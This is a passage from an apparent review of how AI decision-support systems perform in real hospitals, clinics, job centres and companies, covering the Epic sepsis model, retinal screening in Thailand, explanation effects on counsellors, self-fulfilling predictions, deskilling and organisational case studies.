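The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better on the scenarios on their own, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people would benefit. The participants were also reading about invented patients. Someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

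Common ways of testing medical chatbots would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored over 80 percent on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20 percent. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, much more often than real people did. They also did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

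## Observations of decision systems in use

Most participants in laboratory experiments know that nobody will suffer if they are wrong. Studies of systems in use involve real patients and jobseekers, busy staff with settled habits, and conditions that researchers did not arrange. These studies can reveal problems that experimenters would not have thought to include, but researchers have less control over possible causes. If a hospital's results change after it installs a system, the reason may be the system, a different mix of patients or a staff shortage.

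### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version.

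In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

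Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the threshold was low, which suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The hospital's threshold was also within Epic's recommended range.

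Epic and the researchers both cited 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic described them as people whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers pointed out that they were only 7 percent of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see its full formula and inputs (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). But administrators can't tell from a formula how well the model works on their own hospital's patients.

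Much of the discrepancy came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, and they miss some.

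The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
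| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores before clinicians also ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than guessing. Part of the drop may be because patients' records contain less information at that stage. Still, a doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees a high score may take it as independent confirmation, even though the score partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The user–model gap looks small in such a case, but the agreement is weak evidence about the patient's condition.

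Other hospitals had similar trouble with Epic's sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and reports an average AUC of 0.65. It attributes almost all the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

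### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each version and each system, they set the threshold that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

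| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better everywhere. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the improvement doesn't come from using those signs.

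However, the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The figures also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the new version is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases.

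In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Even the new version's results depend on the evaluation method. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, which the usual method reduces to one score per patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* why this makes the model look better than it is. For patients who develop sepsis, the method uses only the scores from shortly before onset and so ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms.

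On 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, the usual method gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second result is closer to what a ward nurse would experience. But these hospitals had not tuned the model. At the four health systems that had, Wong and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored each prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours.

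Hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who developed sepsis had often triggered a false alarm earlier, so muting suppressed the later, correct alert. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

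These studies measure how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether its alerts save lives.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

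Nurses at these clinics had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist elsewhere. Results usually took a week or two if an image looked normal. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that confirming a diagnosis could take up to ten weeks, while the system could give a result in ten minutes.

The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones instead of making unreliable predictions. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses resented this when they saw no sign of disease in the image, and sometimes spent time retaking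 or editing it. The system also processed images over the internet, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible if the aim is to avoid a wrong diagnosis, but the patient then has to make another trip. An accuracy figure that covers only the accepted images does not reflect these extra trips. The problem was a mismatch between the images the developers expected and those a busy clinic could produce, and an explanation of the system's diagnoses would not have solved it.

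Some of the nurses hoped to use the system to improve their own reading of images. Others wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 people in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5 percent for the specialists who checked its work. It caught 91.4 percent of cases, and the specialists caught 84.8 percent. A system can therefore match specialists on the images it reads and still disrupt a clinic. Google continued the project and announced support for about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years (Google, 2025).

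### When counsellors disagreed with an explanation

The employment-service experiment by Wan and colleagues is one of the few randomised tests of explanations in real work. It ran in a European Union country from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors had to rate each newly registered jobseeker's risk of spending a year or more out of work as low, medium or high. They saw an algorithm's rating, which they could keep or replace. At three randomly chosen job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest, while the 77 counsellors at three other centres did not.

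Wan, Belo and colleagues had already found that explanations raised counsellors' confidence when the listed features matched their beliefs. Their second analysis, in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), examined what happened when a feature contradicted those beliefs.

The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from decisions at the centres without explanations, rather than asking them directly. Counsellors there tended to lower the algorithm's risk assessment for college graduates, which suggests they thought a degree protects people from long unemployment. In the algorithm's assessments, however, a degree was associated with higher risk. The researchers identified such a conflict only for college education.

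They then checked the final assessments against whether people found work, using data collected in December 2021. The main analysis covers 5,728 cases in which the algorithm predicted a high risk. Counsellors who saw explanations were less accurate than those who didn't, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six features and by 13.9 points when it was. The conflict therefore accounts for an extra loss of 10.4 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4.5 to 16.3).

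Most of the extra loss occurred when counsellors overrode the algorithm. Overridden assessments were less accurate than retained ones in every group, but by different amounts. The figures below, in percentage points, follow from the published regression, which allows for the algorithm's risk score and the date:

| | College education not among the top six features | College education among them |
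|---|---|---|
| Counsellors saw no explanation | 43 | 16 |
| Counsellors saw the explanation | 39 | 28 |

When counsellors saw no explanations, their overrides did the least harm in cases where a degree was an important factor, perhaps because they knew something useful about graduates or weighed the rest of the file sensibly. When they saw explanations, their overrides in these cases were worse. Wan and colleagues think the explanations made counsellors focus on the feature they disputed and overlook everything else. A counsellor who reads that a degree raises the risk may find this absurd and reject the whole assessment, including the parts that are right.

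When the explanation listed college education, counsellors who kept the algorithm's assessment became more confident, and those who overrode it became less confident. Their doubt was justified, but they overrode the assessment anyway.

The researchers did not measure attention, and other explanations are possible. They randomised the six centres rather than the 156 counsellors, so local differences could have affected the results. If graduates found work more easily near the three centres with explanations, the algorithm's high-risk predictions for graduates would have been wrong more often there, whether or not counsellors saw explanations. In their earlier paper, Wan and colleagues argue that differences between centres are unlikely to explain their results on confidence, because the effect grew as more features matched counsellors' beliefs. This argument does not cover accuracy.

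The COVID-19 pandemic also began during the experiment. The analysis allows for a general change over time but not for one that affected graduates differently at different centres. Because only one feature was in conflict, the result may be due to something particular to graduates rather than to disagreement in general.

In theory, a user who learns where the model disagrees with them can correct a mistake, but these counsellors could not find out whose belief was wrong because nobody told them what later happened to the people they had assessed. Wan and colleagues recommend giving them that feedback and explaining why the algorithm links a degree to higher risk. They acknowledge that in another setting the users' belief could be the correct one, and the conflict might then improve decisions.

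### Predictions that change the outcome

The assessments in the employment service may have affected the outcomes. If a counsellor arranges training for someone because they rated that person as high risk, and the training leads to a job, the rating will look wrong even though it may have been correct.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts short survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have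 helped.

Invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy helps only the first group:

| | Fast-growing: alive after six months | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |

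Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and the hospital widened the difference by acting on that prediction. If developers then retrained the model on the new records, its survival estimate for these patients would fall from 40 to 20 percent, and withholding treatment would look even more reasonable.

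If doctors had acted on the pneumonia model's low risk scores for asthma patients, the resulting deaths would have been evidence against the model. In this case, however, the records appear to confirm that the doctors were right.

A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which for a simple case, where the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups:

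| Old policy | New policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat those with good prospects | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with good prospects | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row covers a common use. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them an effective drug. These patients then have fewer heart attacks, so their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

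Calibration is more informative here than AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model must therefore become less well calibrated. A harmful model will too, as will one whose patients have changed for unrelated reasons, so a loss of calibration is a reason to investigate but is not enough to judge the model.

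This work uses proofs and simulations, not observations of patients. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and their models use many features. The work shows that a model can have good accuracy after deployment even when using it causes harm, but not how often this happens.

### Loss of skill

A system can also change its users. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

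In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the centres used the software only on some days. On the days without it, doctors found adenomas in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that doctors had become used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them.

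The study can't establish that using the software eroded the doctors' skill, because it compares two periods and includes no centres that lacked the software in both. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. On days with the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also lower than before it was introduced. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that drop, since the doctors had the software's help. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without the software.

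Even if the software did cause the fall, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have lost a habit of attention, which might return within days with practice. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding what to do if the software fails, because a trainee who had never learned to search without prompts would need teaching.

### What monitoring can detect

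Some problems show up before anyone knows a patient's outcome. A clinic can count rejected images, and a hospital can count missing blood tests, alerts per shift and how often staff override the system. These counts take little time or effort to collect and would have exposed the trouble in Thailand within days, but they don't show whether the system's advice was right.

Outcomes are harder to interpret because the system's advice may have changed them. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without early treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to prevent 10 of these cases, only 10 of the flagged patients will be recorded as having sepsis, and the model's precision will appear to be 10% instead of 20%.

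Alerts can also inflate their own measured accuracy by changing what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they had organ trouble and their doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organ trouble has another cause, the alert will be recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. The hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

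One way to avoid the problem is to run a model silently, without showing staff its scores. The Boston hospitals did this, so their alerts could not have influenced diagnosis or treatment. But a silent test can't show how staff would respond to alerts, and it has to happen before a hospital depends on the system. The four health systems in the larger study couldn't switch off alerts for a comparison because they needed them for patient care.

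Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment gives better evidence of whether a model helps them, although other changes at the hospital can distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also criticise American and European drug regulators' guidance for concentrating on predictive performance, a measure that would not have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example.

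Such trials need enough hospitals or clinics to even out local differences, and the employment-service experiment's six centres were too few for this. They can also take a long time, because a prediction that a jobseeker will be out of work for a year can't be confirmed until the year is over.

Monitoring users' unaided skills requires them to do some work without the system. The Polish centres could measure unaided detection only because they still performed some colonoscopies without the software. A hospital that used the software for every examination would not discover a loss of skill until the software failed.

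## Case studies of organisations building decision systems

Before a hospital or job centre starts using a decision system, somebody decides what it should predict, which data it should learn from and what its users will see. In case studies, researchers follow organisations while they make these decisions, interviewing the people involved or watching them work. This can reveal how a mismatch arose and what people did about it, but it rarely measures how large the mismatch was before or after they acted.

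### Three projects and six gaps

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues followed three projects between 2019 and 2022. A state revenue agency in Australia wanted to identify people at risk of falling behind on their land tax, so that call-centre staff could step in early. It hired a software vendor, which trained a model on about 200 million records covering nearly 100,000 taxpayers over seven years. An Australian state health department developed a system to warn triage nurses about patients in an emergency waiting room who might be developing sepsis. An American conglomerate built a system to check the written safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year, which hundreds of its safety staff had been doing. The tax and contractor systems went into use, while the sepsis system had only been piloted.

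The researchers held 15 interviews with 11 people, lasting about 12 hours in total. They also examined documents, screenshots and demonstrations of the systems.

Their framework separates data scientists, who build the model, from domain experts, who use it. Unlike the seven-gap framework, it includes a gap between people:

| Gap between | Example from the projects |
|---|---|
| Domain experts and the model | Tax staff may not know how to treat a predicted risk of 90 percent |
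| Domain experts and the domain | Nurses rely on a pulse of 120 to recognise sepsis |
| Data scientists and the model | A data scientist can't follow what happens inside a neural network |
| Data scientists and the domain | A data scientist doesn't know whether three late payments are a warning sign |
| Data scientists and domain experts | A data scientist and a safety manager read the same document differently |
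| The model and the domain | The tax model lacks details of why people pay late |

A gap in understanding between staff and data scientists can widen the gaps between users' mental models, the AI model and real conditions. For example, if tax staff never mention that a payment plan changes the due date, the data scientists may count people who pay on the agreed day as late, and the model will learn the mistake.

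### People explaining to people

In the early stages of all three projects, most explanations passed between people. The leader of the tax collections team explained each step to the developers, from the first notice to legal action. A business architect from the vendor asked the agency's staff questions such as whether three late payments meant a high risk, and relayed the answers to the data scientists. Feature attribution could not have supplied this information because the model didn't contain it yet.

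The developers also explained the model to the staff. They warned against sending letters automatically, even to people with a predicted risk of 90 percent. If that figure is accurate, ten of every 100 such letters would go to people who were not going to become debtors. They also showed why the model needed fuller notes of conversations with taxpayers, so explaining the model could improve the data and, later, the model itself. In the sepsis project, the data team started with measurements clinicians already used and planned to add unfamiliar ones gradually, so that the complexity wouldn't put clinicians off.

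These projects welcomed experts from the start, but the developers of a hiring system at a large international organisation originally wanted to get the experts "out the loop". *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) followed the system's construction for two years and found that the developers ended up alternating between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. Experts were therefore needed even in a project that set out to exclude them.

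Experts and data scientists often need somebody to translate between them. In the sepsis project the clinical director did this, but wanted the two groups to eventually be able to talk without help. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues present such intermediaries as purely helpful, but some of their evidence comes from the intermediaries themselves.

Intermediaries can also gain power. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on a 31-month study of the Dutch police, who had introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers translated its predictions for police managers. They began as messengers, became interpreters and ended up as curators of the predictions. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, an earlier paper by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, reports that the intelligence officers' role was at first only to support the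 police, but they increasingly steered police action. Their work also strengthened police officers' belief that the algorithm made better decisions than human experts.

Some of that belief may have been misplaced. If an intelligence officer drops predictions that look implausible and adds local knowledge to the rest, managers may credit the algorithm with the officer's judgement when the results are good. An organisation could distinguish the two contributions by storing each original prediction alongside the version the officer passes on.

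### What the experts discovered

In the tax project, the agency found that it had misunderstood two groups of late payers. Some people who had been on interest-free payment plans in earlier years had missed the due date for no apparent reason. The system's charts of each customer's history helped the data scientists show that many of them thought the plan was still running. Some people under 35 had failed to pay despite many letters, and the agency had no record of contacting them digitally. Its staff realised that these people might be willing to pay but had not updated their addresses.

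In the second case, the data alone could not show why people did not respond to letters. They may have moved, but they may also have been short of money or unwilling to pay. The agency roughly tested its explanation, that the addresses were wrong, by emailing people under 35 instead. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that more of them then paid on time, but give no figures and no comparison group. Even if email caused the improvement, it may have done so because people find emails easier to act on, not because the old addresses were wrong.

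The sepsis project challenged a rule of thumb. According to the clinical director, people treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis and a pulse of 119 as a sign that the patient didn't have it. This rule is too crude, because a patient with a pulse of 119, a fever and falling blood pressure may be in more danger than one whose pulse is 125 from running.

However, a warning system needs a cut-off too. If the screen marks patients in red at a risk of 50 percent, a patient at 49 percent stays unmarked. Any advantage over the old thresholds must come from how the model combines the measurements. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't report how many cases the nurses missed or the model caught. They write that the discovery helped nurses move beyond the old thresholds, but they interviewed no triage nurses. The nurses still had to follow the official sepsis procedure, so even if they changed their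 minds, they may not have acted differently.

At the conglomerate, the compliance manager who had developed the assessment criteria took part in a blind test. The manager and an early version of the system assessed the same few documents about keeping machinery switched off during repairs. When they disagreed, the manager at first insisted that the system was wrong. A data scientist then pointed to the relevant passage, and the manager admitted the mistake.

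This is better evidence than the nurses' supposed change of mind, because the manager described the experience first-hand and could check the answer in the document. The passage served the same purpose as the path drawn through a maze in the verification experiments. But one expert's errors on a few documents don't show that the system makes fewer errors than its reviewers.

### Explaining half of a model

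The tax team wanted a model that was accurate and easy to explain, so it combined a neural network with a random forest. A random forest pools the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. It can also report feature importances, which rank the inputs by how much the forest relies on them. The team's data scientist said the network was hard to explain but that the forest's feature importances could show users "why the model says it this way".

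The random forest's feature importances describe the forest faithfully, but they don't explain the combined model, which averages the forest's risk estimate with the neural network's. Suppose the forest puts a taxpayer's risk at 30 percent and the network puts it at 90 percent. The average is 60 percent, and the team flags everyone above 50, so this taxpayer is flagged. The forest on its own would not have flagged them. If late payments rank highest in the forest's importances, staff will blame late payments, although the network may have reacted to something else entirely.

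Feature importances also usually describe the model as a whole, so they would not explain this taxpayer's score even if the team used only the forest. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that the combination was far more interpretable than a neural network, but this is true only of the forest's share of the prediction. The team could instead have applied LIME or SHAP to the combined score, or searched for a change that would bring it below 50 percent.

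The other two teams took different approaches. The sepsis team began with logistic regression, the easiest model to explain. When a more complex model proved clearly more accurate, the team looked into adding a simple approximation of it. The contractor system highlighted the smallest set of words or excerpts behind each assessment, much as SEDC does for web pages, and let reviewers open the original document. This is probably the most useful of the three approaches for a reviewer, because the highlighted text is also the evidence for the assessment.

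### Disputed ground truth

In medicine, the experts who supply the right answers may disagree, and there may be no way to settle the matter, whereas a safety reviewer can settle many disagreements by rereading the document. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months at a large American hospital whose managers were evaluating five AI tools for radiology. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews.

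All five tools came with impressive scores. The brain tumour scores in the table measure overlap with an expert's outline, and the others are AUCs or similar measures:

| Tool | Reported score | Source of the right answers in the hospital's own test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of two radiologists | Further exploration |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior radiologist | Further exploration |
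| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two radiologists | Further exploration |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

None of the tools met expectations in the hospital's tests. The brain tumour tool, for example, included part of the scalp in its outline and missed important parts of the tumour. The evidence is mainly the managers' reactions, so it is unclear how far the scores fell.

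The managers began to doubt their own answers as they looked for the cause. The senior radiologist's outline of a tumour had patchy areas, and colleagues described different ways of drawing it. Their field has several accepted standards that give different results. Bone age assessment has the same problem. Suppose radiologists at one hospital would put a child's bone age at ten and those at another would put it at nine. A tool that answers "ten" is right at the first hospital and wrong at the second. No further test can establish which hospital is correct, so the size of the model–domain gap depends on whose standard the evaluators adopt.

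For breast cancer, biopsies and long-term follow-up give more reliable answers, but they take time and money, and the hospital relied mostly on a radiologist's opinion. The managers also learned that the radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the software. In practice, ignoring earlier images would be malpractice, so the comparison left out part of what makes radiologists good at the job.

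*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, a 2026 position paper, notes that "ground truth" has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s. One definition in that field is information measured directly at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of remote data. A radiologist's label, however, is an interpretation of an image, so comparing it with a tool's output can show that the two differ but not which is wrong.

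The managers still found reasons to continue with three tools. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm. One manager called the existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be an improvement. But the managers could not identify a benefit of the breast tools that justified the risk of new errors, and the ultrasound tool made radiologists spend extra time drawing boxes around each lesion.

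### Changing the answers and changing the work

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that an organisation can also narrow the gap between model and domain by changing what it accepts as true. This argument mixes changes in belief with changes in the domain itself. When clinicians stop relying on a pulse of 120, they correct a belief, but the disease stays the same. The tax agency changes the domain when it replaces letters with emails, because this alters how people behave.

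A change in the domain can create a new mismatch between the model and real conditions. If the tax model has learned that people under 35 often pay late, it may overestimate their risk once reminders start reaching them. The agency would then need to retrain it on newer records.

For this purpose, the conglomerate's system let reviewers mark an assessment with a thumbs up or down, leave a comment or override it. The data scientists used these responses to retrain the model. The reviewers had previously followed no standard procedure, but as part of the project they agreed to read each document from start to finish and then go through the criteria one by one. The company also restructured documents so that software could process them more easily.

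These changes should make assessments more consistent, but consistent assessments can still be wrong. Suppose the system and its reviewers agree on 80 of 100 documents at first and on 95 a year later. They may have corrected each other's mistakes on the additional 15, or they may have come to share them. To find out, the company could ask reviewers who had never seen the system's output to assess a sample. That would still test only the paperwork, and a contractor may have an excellent written policy but ignore it on site, just as a patient with low medical costs may be very ill.

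The sepsis team made a different kind of mistake when it planned its system around the official procedure, in which nurses check patients' details on a screen and walk around the waiting area to look for changes. It discovered that the nurses were too busy to make these rounds. A system designed to supplement their observations would have had few to supplement, so the team had to rethink its plan. More accurate predictions would not have fixed this, because a warning helps only if somebody has time to act on it.

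### Colleagues' comments beside the advice

Users can also explain a system's advice to one another. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a technology company that spent $5 million on Kuro, a system that recommended prices for deals usually worth $500,000 to $2 million. Kuro was 90 percent accurate by the company's measure and displayed its confidence and the three most important factors behind each price, but only 10 percent of the sales staff used it.

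Interviews and workshops revealed several reasons. Inexperienced sellers thought of Kuro as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Experienced sellers thought they knew better than Kuro. Anyone who overrode a price faced audits and had to refer the matter to someone more senior. One seller didn't know what to do with the confidence figure. The sellers wanted to see how their colleagues had responded to similar recommendations.

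The project team set up a shared spreadsheet in which sellers recorded whether they had accepted a borderline price and gave a tweet-length reason. Within a week, it had more than 400 entries and use of Kuro had risen to 42 percent. The company then built the idea into Kuro, showing beside each recommendation who had done what, when and why, and use rose to 87 percent.

A colleague's note can contain information the model lacks, such as a client's complaint about a late delivery. It can also make disagreement feel acceptable. But Ehsan and colleagues measured use, not the quality of the prices, and a junior seller may copy a senior colleague's mistake as readily as a good decision. The company also had no comparison group, and one of the researchers had worked on the project, so part of the increase in use may reflect the attention Kuro was receiving.

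### Radiologists who questioned the advice

Even when most people use a tool, they may treat its advice very differently. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines how 40 radiologists used AI tools in three departments of the hospital from the ground-truth study, which was under way at the same time. Over ten months, the researchers documented more than 1,000 diagnoses, including some made without AI. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, which came without reasons. In each department, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the observed cases.

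Only the lung cancer specialists regularly took the tool's results into account. When it marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan, adjusted the contrast and compared the scan with earlier ones. One radiologist, shown three possible nodules he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation".

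The breast cancer specialists usually dismissed the tool's marks after a brief look. Each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The bone age specialists received answers such as "11 years 8 months", although their reference book shows only one standard image for each year. When they disagreed with the tool, they rechecked the same X-ray and book, and rarely changed their minds.

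The lung specialists had more evidence to check, since a CT scan contains many slices and a hand X-ray is a single image. They also valued the tool's ability to find nodules they might have missed. But the departments differed in diseases, tools, images and workloads, so the study can't isolate the cause. It also doesn't show that the lung specialists made better decisions, because the researchers didn't know what later happened to the patients.

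Explanations might have encouraged more radiologists to question the results. The bone age tool's underlying method could produce saliency maps, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature. *Unlocking the black box*, based on 28 interviews with clinicians in Norway and Egypt, reports that explanations led them to question AI systems more. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that such questioning can improve doctors' own practice, so designers should let them see how a model reaches its recommendations. However, the interviews in Norway and Egypt used hypothetical scenarios, without the pressure of a full waiting list. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make engagement easier but not to guarantee it, since reading them also takes time.

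### What interviews can show

The cases all show that developers need knowledge their data don't contain, and that users need more than a score. Experts changed their minds when they could inspect a passage in a document, a taxpayer's history or another slice of a scan. Intermediaries helped developers and users understand each other in Australia, but in the Dutch police they gained influence over decisions.

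Interviews are useful for finding facts that nobody thought to record, such as the missing rounds or the sellers' fear of contradicting Kuro, but they are much weaker evidence that a gap has closed. People who helped build a system may want to see it as a success, and may misremember what they believed two years earlier. The domain experts Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed were a team leader, a clinical director and a compliance manager, all of whom had contributed to the projects. Their views may differ from those of the staff who have to use the system on every shift.

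The researchers also chose projects that had made a real effort to explain their systems. Because they didn't compare these with similar projects that made no such effort, they can't tell how much the explanations contributed. They acknowledge that the study covers few cases and informants, and that some of the practices may be less successful in the long run.

Observation avoids some of these problems. All the radiologists clicked to see the AI results, so they would all have appeared as users in a usage log. Lebovitz and colleagues watched them work and could tell which of them examined the results and which dismissed them.

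To find out whether an explanation has closed a gap, researchers need to test before and after it. For the user–model gap, they could ask nurses to predict which new patients the system will flag. For the user–domain gap, they could ask safety reviewers to assess documents without the system, then compare the reviewers' answers with an independent panel's. For the model–domain gap, they could compare the tax model's predictions with later payments, while allowing for the agency's own efforts to prevent debts. Researchers would still need interviews, because they couldn't tell from a poor score that nurses had stopped making rounds.

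### Organisations that buy finished systems

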